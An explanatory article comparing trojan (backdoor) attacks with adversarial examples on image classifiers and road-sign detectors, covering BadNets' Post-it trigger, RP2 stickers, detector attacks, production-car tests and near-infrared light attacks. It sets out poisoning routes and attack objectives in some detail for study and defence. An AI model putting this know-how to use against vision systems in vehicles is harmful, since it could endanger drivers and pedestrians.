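# Trojan triggers in the physical world: targeted misclassification and how it differs from adversarial examples

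## Two ways to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model during training or by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, which makes it give an answer the attacker chose in advance. Some triggers are ordinary physical objects, such as a sticker on a road sign or a pair of sunglasses. The model's camera captures them, so nobody has to edit an image file.

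Adversarial examples, an older line of research, can produce the same wrong answers. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and computes a change to the input that makes the model misclassify it. People easily confuse adversarial examples with trojan triggers because, in a photograph, both can look like a stop sign with something stuck on it.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, and outputs a score for each possible label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced trojans of this kind for image classifiers, began with a small standard network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes in 784 numbers (a 28-by-28 grey image) and outputs ten scores. It has several layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products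 and a constant, and passes every sum through a simple non-linear function. A final step rescales the scores so that they add up to one, and the label with the highest score is the output. The classifier is usually written $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the image and $\theta$ is all the weights and constants.

Training sets the weights $\theta$ using many correctly labelled images and a loss function, which is small when the network gives the right label a high score and large when it does not. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. The weights are then fixed, and the owner checks accuracy on images held back from training. The digit network of Gu and colleagues got 99.5% of such images right. Nothing in the procedure defines a seven or a stop sign, so the weights can encode any regularity in the training images that lowers the loss,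 even one a person would consider irrelevant.

An untargeted error is any wrong label, while a targeted misclassification is the specific wrong label the attacker chose. For example, if the attacker wants a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign, classifying it as a yield sign doesn't count. Targeted errors are usually harder to cause but more useful to the attacker.

### The same loss with a different unknown

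Write $y^*$ for the label the attacker wants. The adversarial attacker takes the trained weights $\theta$ as given and searches for a change $\delta$ to the image:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

Attackers normally limit the size of $\delta$, since otherwise they could simply swap in a different picture. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who made the first such attack on deep image classifiers in 2013, built the limit into the objective. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), they minimised a constant $c$ times the squared distance between the altered and original images, plus the loss for the target label. They varied $c$ to look for the image closest to the original that still got the target label. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) describes one result,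 a column of altered images that the network all labelled as an ostrich.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of why a change too small to see can be enough. Suppose a single unit multiplies $n$ inputs by $n$ weights and sums the results. If every input moves by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so moving each one by a single step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 shifts the sum about 590 times as much as moving one value of average weight across its entire range. Random noise of the same size has little effect because the increases and decreases mostly cancel.

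Real networks are not one big sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the trick to carry over. To find the right direction for each pixel, they computed how the loss changes with the input while the weights stay fixed. This is the same calculation that training uses, pointed at the pixels instead of the weights. In their simplest test, a classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99% when each pixel could move by up to a quarter of its range. (With only two labels there is just one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted errors coincide.)

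The trojan attacker works on $\theta$ itself. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the training problem as a sum of two parts, for $n$ clean images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and $m$ images $x'_j$ that contain the trigger:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\,y^*\big)$$

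Minimizing the first part alone is ordinary training. The second part falls only if the network gives the attacker's label to images with the trigger. As long as the trigger never appears in the clean images, a network can make both parts small by giving the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present and classifying normally otherwise.

In 2017 it was an open question whether a network of ordinary size had room for a trojan. Gu and colleagues pictured the ideal trojan as two extra networks, one to detect the trigger and one to supply the false labels. But an attacker who has to deliver a model of a fixed design can't add networks, so the whole rule has to fit into the existing weights. It did fit in the digit experiments, where the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the corner. Some of the filters in the network's first layer appeared to respond only to the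 trigger.

The contrast between changing the input and changing the weights is incomplete, because a trojan attack does both. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) treats the two changes as ways to lower the same loss. Changing the input reduces fidelity, meaning that the picture no longer looks quite like the original, while changing the weights reduces specificity, meaning that the model may start to misbehave on other inputs. The paper's formula for a trojan minimises over the trigger and the weights together. The changed weights make the model respond to the trigger, but the attack has no effect until somebody shows the model the trigger. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), likewise describes trojan attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training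 data and test data.

That double access lets the trojan attacker choose almost any trigger, at least in principle, while an adversarial attacker has to compute a change that depends on the model. Gu and colleagues also expected trojans to survive any future fix for adversarial examples. They regarded adversarial examples as bugs in honestly trained models, whereas trojans rely on what a neural network is meant to do, which is to detect some property of an input and treat such inputs specially. This is a good argument, and it makes it hard to imagine a training method that rules out trojans and still produces a useful classifier.

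### How a trojan gets in

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists six ways to plant a backdoor. The experiments of Gu and colleagues and of Wenger and colleagues rely on three of them, which differ a good deal in what the attacker has to control.

Data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns, requires the least access. In the version that Wenger and colleagues study, the attacker adds some wrongly labelled images to the training set but has no control over the training procedure, the network's design or its weights. This is plausible because, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, the builders of large datasets collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. An outsider can post corrupted images and wait for a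 scraper to collect them, or send them directly to whoever is building the dataset. Controlling the labels is harder. If someone else does the labelling, the attacker needs poisoned images whose labels look correct, and according to Vassilev and colleagues this typically takes more of them. To use a physical trigger, the attacker also needs photographs with the object in them. For face recognition, that meant pictures of people from the dataset wearing it.

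When training is outsourced, the attacker is the contractor. The customer sends the training data and a description of the network, and receives the trained weights. The contractor can add training examples, change the training settings or set weights directly. The only limits are that the contractor cannot change the network's design or access the images the customer has kept for testing.

An attacker who publishes a trojaned model controls its weights only until somebody downloads them. Many users then retrain part of the network on their own images with their own labels, so the trojan has to survive a procedure that the attacker never sees. Gao and colleagues note that an attacker who does not know the new labels cannot steer the trigger towards one of them, and can at best lower accuracy whenever the trigger is present. Neither problem arises when a user runs the downloaded model unchanged.

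(The other three routes on the list run through tampered software libraries, training shared among many devices, and changes to the weights in memory after the model is already in service.)

An adversarial attacker needs none of this access but does need information. The strongest attacks assume full knowledge of the model. Weaker ones query the model, often fewer than a thousand times according to Vassilev and colleagues, or use a substitute model to find inputs that may also fool the original. In the same taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. The documented cases they list involve a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of which uses a camera.

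### Digital or physical is a separate matter

A trojan attack requires a compromised model, while an adversarial example works on an unaltered one. Either can be digital or physical, depending on where the change enters at the moment of attack. The attacker adds a digital trigger or adversarial change to the image file after capture, which requires access to the system between the camera and the model. Wenger and colleagues call this a rather strong assumption. A physical trigger or adversarial change is in the scene itself, so the attacker doesn't need that access but gives up control over lighting, angle and distance.

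| | Digital: added to the image file | Physical: present in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial example** (untampered model) | Photographs with small computed changes, all labelled "ostrich" (Szegedy and colleagues) | Computed black and white stickers on a road sign (described by Vassilev and colleagues) |
| **Trojan** (tampered model) | A bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit (Gu and colleagues) | A yellow Post-it note on a stop sign (Gu and colleagues) |

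The two cells in the right-hand column are easy to confuse because both show a classifier misreading a road sign with something stuck to it. The stickers in the upper cell work because someone computed their pattern against a model that had not been tampered with. The Post-it note in the lower cell has no computed pattern, and it works because someone had already trained the model to respond to a yellow square. Readers cannot tell which attack happened from a report of a "sticker attack" that omits the model's history.

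### What the numbers count

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, $m/(n+m)$ for $m$ poisoned examples and $n$ clean ones. With 100 poisoned images and 300 clean ones, it is 25%. Some papers compute it differently. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies equal in number to a fraction $p$ of the original dataset, which gives a poisoning rate of $p/(1+p)$ by the definition above.

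Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that get the result the attacker wanted. This rate means little unless the reader knows whether the inputs were edited files or photographs, whether they were counted as single images or video frames, and whether success required the chosen label or any wrong one. The rate can also be above zero with no trigger at work. Wenger and colleagues report 10% in that case because their study took each of ten people in turn as the target, so a model that names everybody correctly still gives the "target" label about one time in ten. Some papers reverse the scale. Gu and colleagues, for example, often report error measured against the attacker's label, so a low figure means that the attack worked.

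To check that the trojan is causing an error, the experimenter runs a clean-model control, which means showing the same trigger to an untampered model. When Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto test images of road signs, the average accuracy of a clean detector fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a detector they had trained to give a random wrong label whenever the square appeared fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. The square alone causes some errors, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, and the trojan causes the rest. This control is even more important for a physical trigger, because a bulky object can make a picture hard for any model to classify.

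### Why a trojaned model passes its accuracy test

An accuracy test measures only clean accuracy, because the test images contain no trigger. The first part of the trojan training objective rewards the model for classifying such images correctly. Gu and colleagues trained 90 trojaned digit networks, one for every pairing of a true digit with a false one, using the single bright pixel as the trigger. The networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a trojan, and for some pairings it was slightly lower. On images with the pixel, the networks failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

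A tester who happened to include the trigger would notice the attack at once, but would have to guess what the trigger was. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner they used is always dark in ordinary digits, and under the NIST glossary's definition of the attack, the trigger must seldom occur where the model normally operates. Cruder poisoning lowers overall accuracy, so it shows up in routine monitoring.

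The test does limit how heavily an attacker can poison the data if the customer refuses any model below a strict accuracy threshold. In the digit experiments, as the share of triggered images in training grew, error on clean images rose and error on triggered images fell. But the attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

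## A stop sign with computed stickers

The best-known physical adversarial example is a real stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) got one road-sign classifier to label such a sign as a 45 speed limit and another to label it as an 80 speed limit. Unlike a Post-it note shown to a trojaned model, the stickers had to exploit what the networks had learned in normal training, because nobody had tampered with either model.

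### Why faint changes get lost

A digital attack that uses changes too small to see works only while each pixel's change goes in the right direction. If the picture shifts or shrinks slightly, the increases and decreases no longer line up with the model's weights, and the pattern may have little more effect than random noise.

As a car moves, its distance and angle to a sign change, so the sign shifts and changes size in the camera's picture from frame to frame. Eykholt and colleagues describe three further obstacles to a physical attack. A camera sensor may not register very small differences in colour. A digital attack usually alters the background as well, but an attacker who can only reach the sign can't change what is behind it. Printers can produce only some colours, and they get some of those slightly wrong.

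A faint change can sometimes survive all this. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier printed digitally altered photographs on paper, and many of them still fooled a classifier through a phone camera, although that experiment did not vary the angle or distance. But *VIPA* (2026), a paper on attacks with projected light, states that subtle changes rarely survive capture by a camera and that robust ones often rely on conspicuous shapes or textures. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers visible but disguised them as graffiti, which people are used to seeing on road signs.

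### The objective, term by term

The group called its method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It extends the targeted attack from the previous section, with $\delta$ again the change and $y^*$ the attacker's label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\,\lVert M\delta\rVert_p\;+\;\mathrm{NPS}(M\delta)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

$M$ is the mask, a grid the size of the image with ones where the stickers may go and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying $\delta$ by the mask removes any change outside the permitted area, which solves the background problem and lets the attacker choose the outline of the stickers. The double bars denote the size of the remaining change, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that size counts. A higher $\lambda$ gives a fainter pattern but usually makes the attack less successful. When the group raised $\lambda$ for a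 right-turn sign and confined the change to the arrow, the classifier gave the chosen label in 11 of 15 test positions and some other wrong label in the remaining four.

The second term is a printability score, which the group borrowed from research on printed glasses that fool face recognition. If $R$ is the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ the set of colours a printer can produce, the score is:

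$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R}\ \prod_{p'\in P}\lvert\hat p-p'\rvert$$

For each colour in the pattern, this penalty multiplies together the distances from that colour to all the printable colours. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero. A colour far from anything printable adds a lot to the penalty.

The last term is the loss, averaged over a collection of many views of the sign, $X^V$. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are synthetic variations that crop, brighten or distort the picture. The function $T_i$ fits the pattern to each view, so that when the sign appears at a slant, the stickers do too. The same $\delta$ is used for every view, so a pattern that fools the classifier from straight ahead but fails from the side has a high average loss. The search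 therefore favours patterns that work fairly well across all the views.

Athalye and colleagues introduced this averaging under the name Expectation over Transformation, and used it to make 3D-printed objects that classifiers misclassified from varying viewpoints. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) describes the idea as simply adding random distortions at each step of the search. Athalye and colleagues generated all their variations synthetically. Eykholt and colleagues thought this could miss subtle physical effects, so they added real photographs.

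### What the stickers did in 2017

Eykholt and colleagues built both road-sign classifiers using standard designs. One covered 17 common American signs and had a clean accuracy of 91%. The other covered German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and had a clean accuracy of 95.7%. They had full access to the weights of both classifiers and did not establish whether RP2 would work without that access.

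In the laboratory tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. In the road tests, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filmed it with a phone mounted on the car, and classified every tenth frame. They also put computed stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug, and tested them on Inception-v3, a standard classifier for everyday objects.

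| Object and change | Classifier | Chosen wrong label, fixed positions | Chosen wrong label, drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-style lettering | American signs | 66.7% | none reported |
| Printed stop-sign poster, subtly altered | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |
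| Microwave with one sticker (target: phone) | Inception-v3 | 90% | none reported |
| Coffee mug with a sticker (target: cash machine) | Inception-v3 | 71.4% | none reported |

The well-known 100% success rate therefore comes from 15 camera positions, and in some of them the target label won only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier scored the stickered sign 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". Distance and blur can't account for the errors, because an image counted as a success only if the classifier had correctly labelled a clean sign from the same position. Stickers that merely covered part of the sign would also be unlikely to produce the same wrong label all 15 times.

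A bigger weakness was that the group cropped every picture by hand before classifying it, so that the sign sat in the frame just as it had during the search. When they later cropped the pictures more or less at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the American classifier gave the chosen label 70% of the time and the German one 60%. The overall misclassification rates, counting any wrong label, stayed at 90% and 100%, respectively.

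### The argument over detectors

A moving car's camera produces uncropped images, so the car needs an object detector, a model that searches a whole scene, draws a box around each object it finds and labels the contents. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from an early version of the sticker experiment. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

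Lu and colleagues blamed the cropping, because trimming a picture closely around the sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle. The original experiment had therefore tested robustness to distance and angle less severely than it seemed. A detector's boxes are also imprecise, so the pattern lands in a slightly different place within the box each time, and the detector can use the sign's surroundings. The drop under random cropping suggests Lu and colleagues were at least partly right.

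But Lu and colleagues' test was limited because Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers against two small classifiers, and there was no particular reason to expect the same stickers to work on YOLO. The stickers' failure showed that these patterns did not carry over to detectors, but left open whether other patterns could fool one. Lu and colleagues pointed out only that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical attack on a detector, and did not claim that detectors were immune.

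That evidence arrived within months, some of it from the sceptics. Lu, Sibai and Fabry followed up with *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), but Chen and colleagues objected that even people had trouble seeing its altered stop sign against the background.

The sticker group replied more convincingly in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), which adapted RP2 to YOLO v2. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19-by-19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, so any of 1,805 boxes could contain the stop sign. The new loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and the attack succeeded when that probability fell below the detection threshold. The group also varied the sign's size and position in the synthetic views, since a detector has to recognize signs at different sizes and positions.

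The new stickers hid the sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A printed poster covering the whole sign hid it in 72.5% of frames outdoors. The group had not designed the poster for Faster R-CNN, but it hid the sign from that detector in 85.9% of frames indoors and only 40.2% outdoors.

These attacks only made the detector miss the sign, without making it report a label the attacker had chosen. Chen and colleagues achieved a targeted misclassification against Faster R-CNN, again with full access to the model. They altered only the red part of a printed stop sign, leaving the white lettering readable, and the detector labelled it "person" in 87% of indoor photographs. They chose "person" partly because people and stop signs are similar enough in size and shape. They noted that some other targets would need much larger changes, so the attacker's choice of label was somewhat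 restricted.

By mid-2018, the claim that physical patterns could not fool detectors was no longer tenable. Another objection has held up better. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, knock it down or cover it with a picture of another sign, all of which take less skill than computing stickers. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. This objection is hard to answer for attacks that hide a sign. The best reply is probably that people would notice a bag but might ignore graffiti.

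The measurements are also harder to interpret because any patch covers part of the sign. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, put computed patches on a stop sign in front of a small robot car and compared them with plain black and white squares. At 30 centimetres, the large computed patches lowered the detector's stop-sign score by 0.32 to 0.36, and the large plain squares lowered it by 0.23 to 0.27. At 60 centimetres, a large black square lowered the score more than any of the three computed patches. By 90 centimetres, the computed patches had almost no effect. Researchers who run a hiding experiment without plain patches for comparison can therefore attribute to the computed pattern an effect that comes from covering the sign.

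### Tests on production cars

The models discussed so far were all research models, and the strongest results came from attackers who knew the weights. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, written for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They did not say which car was which, but all four came from top-selling brands in the United States.

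One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign to test. For each pair the group tried three published methods of hiding a sign, including RP2. They had no access to the cars' own models, so they computed each pattern twice, against a version of YOLO and against Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would transfer to the cars. They drove past each of the 30 resulting combinations three times. An attack succeeded in a run if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

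Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs and the rest never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average for transfer between models in the papers that introduced the attacks was 51.6%. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and neither method could hide a speed limit sign from it. One of the two successful methods was RP2, which had the lowest transfer rate of the three in the original papers, at 18.9%.

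The experiment has limits. The group drove borrowed and rented cars at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. They also had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had released the code, though their version of RP2 performed almost as well as the original on the original model (60.5% against 63.5%). They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, since it counts every sale by five brands, while the tests covered one model from each of four.

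### What a car remembers

While looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues found a feature they call spatial memorization. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car passes that point, however long that takes. To show this, they parked a car, held up a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the hidden sign after 60 seconds on every run. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for less than three seconds.

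An attack that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a car takes 10 frames of a sign and stores a sign after one detection, and the attack succeeds in each frame independently with probability $p$. The chance of hiding the sign in all 10 frames is $p^{10}$, while the chance of a false sign appearing at least once is $1-(1-p)^{10}$.

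| Success in each frame | Real sign hidden in all 10 frames | False sign appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | over 99.9999% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 0.0006% | 97% |

In this example, an attack that works in 85% of frames would fail to hide the sign four times out of five, while one that works in only 30% of frames would almost always make a false sign appear. Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. Under the same assumptions, an 85% attack would win a vote over 10 frames about 99% of the time. So an attack with the same success rate per frame can be almost certain to succeed or likely to fail, depending on how the car combines its frames.

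Neighbouring frames look alike in real footage, so failures tend to come in runs. This can make the attack more or less likely to hide the sign than it would be if frames were independent. If the attack worked throughout 85% of approaches and failed throughout the rest, it would hide the sign 85% of the time. If it always failed at one particular distance, it would never hide the sign.

The second pattern is closer to what Wang and colleagues measured when they tested RP2 on a research detector with full access to the model. The stickers hid a stop sign in practically every frame between 20 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%. Using a formula much like the one above to allow for memory, they estimated a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. For another method, which its inventors had used both to hide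 stop signs and to make false ones appear, they estimated 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing.

But spatial memorization can't fully explain why the attacks on production cars failed. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that the group fooled was one of the three that had it. Poor transfer to unfamiliar models probably explains much of the rest. Wang and colleagues describe memorization as only one potential major factor.

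### Turning one sign into another

To get a car to treat a stop sign as a speed limit sign, an attack has to produce the false speed limit at least once. It may also have to suppress every correct detection of the stop sign, because a single one could be enough for the car to store it. In the 2017 drive-by test, the classifier labeled 84.8% of the frames as the chosen speed limit. If it labeled even one of the others as "stop", a car with this kind of memory might have stored both signs.

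What happens then depends on the car's rules for conflicting detections. Wang and colleagues considered the possibilities but did not test this kind of attack. If a later detection can't replace an earlier one, the outcome depends on what the system detects first, when the sign is far away and small. If later detections do replace earlier ones, the last moments before the car passes matter most for speed limit signs. With a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternating or side by side, and it is unclear whether that should count as a successful attack.

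Newer experiments fit the idea that making a sign appear is the easier half. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested printed images that most people do not take for road signs. Two production cars displayed a false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning, in 97% of runs. The group cleared each car's memory between runs so that an earlier success could not inflate the figure. Research detectors detected the chosen sign in 83.3% of video frames overall, but in only 47.8% for false stop signs at night.

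In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (NDSS 2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues report the strongest recent result for making a classifier mistake one road sign for another. They shone patterns of near-infrared light, which people can't see but some cameras can, onto road signs. With a stationary camera, all ten patterns made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit, both indoors and outdoors. From a moving car, the attack produced the chosen label in 96.3% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h.

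These tests used the researchers' own cameras, without infrared filters, and research classifiers working on cropped frames. Daylight also makes the attack harder. The physical tests were done at about 1,000 lux, whereas Wang and colleagues tested their cars in sunshine of 25,000 lux or more. In Zimmer and colleagues' simulations, raising the ambient light from 2,000 to 5,000 lux reduced the rate at which a stop sign was misclassified as a speed limit from 97% to 26% for a classifier of American signs, and from 69% to about 1% for a classifier of German ones.

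## A stop sign with a Post-it note

In 2017, Gu and colleagues stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their sign detector labelled it a speed-limit sign because they had trained the detector to respond to a yellow square like the Post-it.

NIST (2025) calls BadNets the first backdoor poisoning attack, and it was also the first well-known trojan that anyone moved from image files to a real scene. In a 2019 journal version of the paper, Gu and colleagues make the narrower claim that the photograph is the first physical demonstration of a trojan attack on traffic-sign detection. But nearly all their measurements come from edited images.

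### The detector and its three triggers

The group played a dishonest contractor whose customer had asked for Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors from the previous section. The network's first part, a stack of five convolutional layers, slides small filters across the picture and records where each filter's pattern occurs. The second part uses those records to propose boxes that might contain a sign. The third part labels each box as one type of sign or as no sign. It consists of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

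The training data came from a collection of 8,612 images of American road signs, with a box and a correct label for each sign. The collection distinguishes many types of sign, but the group used only three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. "Speed limit" here means the whole category rather than a particular speed, whereas Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had to make the classifier output "Speed Limit 45" from a list of 17 signs. With three classes, a misclassified stop sign can receive only two wrong labels.

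Gu and colleagues tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. The group digitally pasted the triggers into copies of the training images. They could scale a trigger to the sign using the dataset's bounding boxes, but the dataset did not record the sign's angle. A trigger pasted onto a slanted sign therefore still faced the camera directly, unlike a real note.

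For each trigger, the group trained two networks. One was meant to label triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and the other was meant to give any triggered sign a random wrong label.

### Results on edited images

The single-target networks did what the attacker wanted on more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger pasted in.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
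| Clean stop signs, correct | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Clean speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean warning signs, correct | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" | none reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

A customer who looked only at average clean accuracy would probably have accepted all three. The network with the flower trigger even scored slightly higher than the one without a Trojan.

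Accuracy on individual classes gives more cause for suspicion. All three trojaned networks got worse at recognising clean speed-limit signs, and the one with the bomb trigger lost 12 percentage points. This may not be a coincidence, because speed limit was the attacker's target label. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) mentions a suggestion from another early trojan paper that a targeted attack will mostly damage accuracy on the target class, and that testers could look for this. The evidence here is only suggestive, because the random-target network with the yellow square also lost about 5 points on speed-limit signs despite having no target class. Still, a customer who checked accuracy class by class would have had reason to query the bomb network.

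Gu and colleagues made the test images in the same way as the poisoned training images, by pasting a flat picture at the bottom of the sign in each photograph. The 90.3% attack success rate shows that the network learned to recognise pasted yellow squares in photographs it had not seen before. It does not measure how often a paper note on a metal sign would work. In the introduction to the 2019 version, however, they attribute the "more than 90%" result to stop signs with a Post-it note attached.

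### One photograph

For the physical test, the researchers stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network with the yellow-square trojan labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a footnote, the researchers say they made sure no cars were nearby and removed the note after taking "the photographs", but they report the result for only one. They don't give the distance or angle, or any result for the same sign without the note or for a network without the trojan given the same picture.

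One photograph is enough to show that the trojan can work with a real Post-it note. The detector had learned its trigger entirely from pasted squares, so it might have come to rely on features peculiar to them, such as their perfectly even colour or sharp edges. A real note has its own shade of yellow, catches the light unevenly and reaches the model through a lens and a sensor.

It can't show how often the trojan works. An attack that succeeded in only one photograph out of five would still have a 20% chance of succeeding in a single trial. Nor does one picture reveal anything about other distances, angles or weather, and the result might have been different if the note had been higher up on the sign. (The next section takes up what happens when a trigger's position or appearance changes.)

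The 95% figure doesn't help with any of this, because it is the network's confidence in one picture, not a success rate. The network gave "speed limit" a score of 0.95 out of 1, which describes how strongly it favoured that label over the others. The score isn't a good guide to whether the label is right, since here the label was wrong. Measuring a success rate requires counting how often the attack works across many pictures. Confidence and success rate can differ widely. In the sticker experiment, for example, a picture counted as a full success even if the wrong label scored only slightly higher than the others.

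People mixed them up almost immediately. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Poison Machine Learning Engines*, the network classified stop signs with a Post-it note as speed-limit signs "with 95% accuracy". IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, went further. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, the page for its programme to detect trojans, uses the same example and states that an attacker could make a self-driving car run a stop sign just by putting a sticky note on it. Gu and colleagues tested a detector on a still picture, without a car or a sequence of frames, so their result doesn't establish this, though it might be true of some car. The page also describes the poisoning as "just a few additional examples", but when Liu and colleagues rebuilt the random-target version of the attack, they added a triggered copy of every training image, a poisoning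 rate of 50%.

### The same square on an honest network

The photograph test had no control, but the test on edited images did. Pasting the yellow square onto test signs lowered the honest network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the random-target network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%.

The square lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 72.6%, but lowered its accuracy on warning signs by less than 4 points. American speed-limit signs have the number in their lower half, so the square may simply have covered it.

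This control also helps with the single-target attack, for which Gu and colleagues don't report the honest network's results. The honest network still labelled 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square correctly, so it labelled at most 18.7% as speed-limit signs. The true figure is probably lower, since some of those errors would have been warning labels or missed signs. The trojaned network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. If the test signs were the same, the trojan accounts for at least 71 of those 90 percentage points.

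An accuracy of 1.3% is far below what a network would get if the square confused it into guessing among the three labels, which is about a third. To be wrong on more than 98% of signs, the network has to recognise the sign and then avoid the correct label. It learned to do this because each poisoned training image was equally likely to have either of the two wrong labels. The network could not learn which wrong label to expect, but it could learn that the correct label was never the answer.

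How the attack success rate is defined matters here as well. Liu and colleagues measured the success of their rebuilt version as the share of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys:

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy on triggered images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}$$

They got about 99%. Gu and colleagues' random-target network scores 98.5% by the same formula. Their clean network scores 8.9%, even though it contains no trojan for the square to trigger. The score for an untargeted attack counts every error, including those that any bulky object on the sign would have caused.

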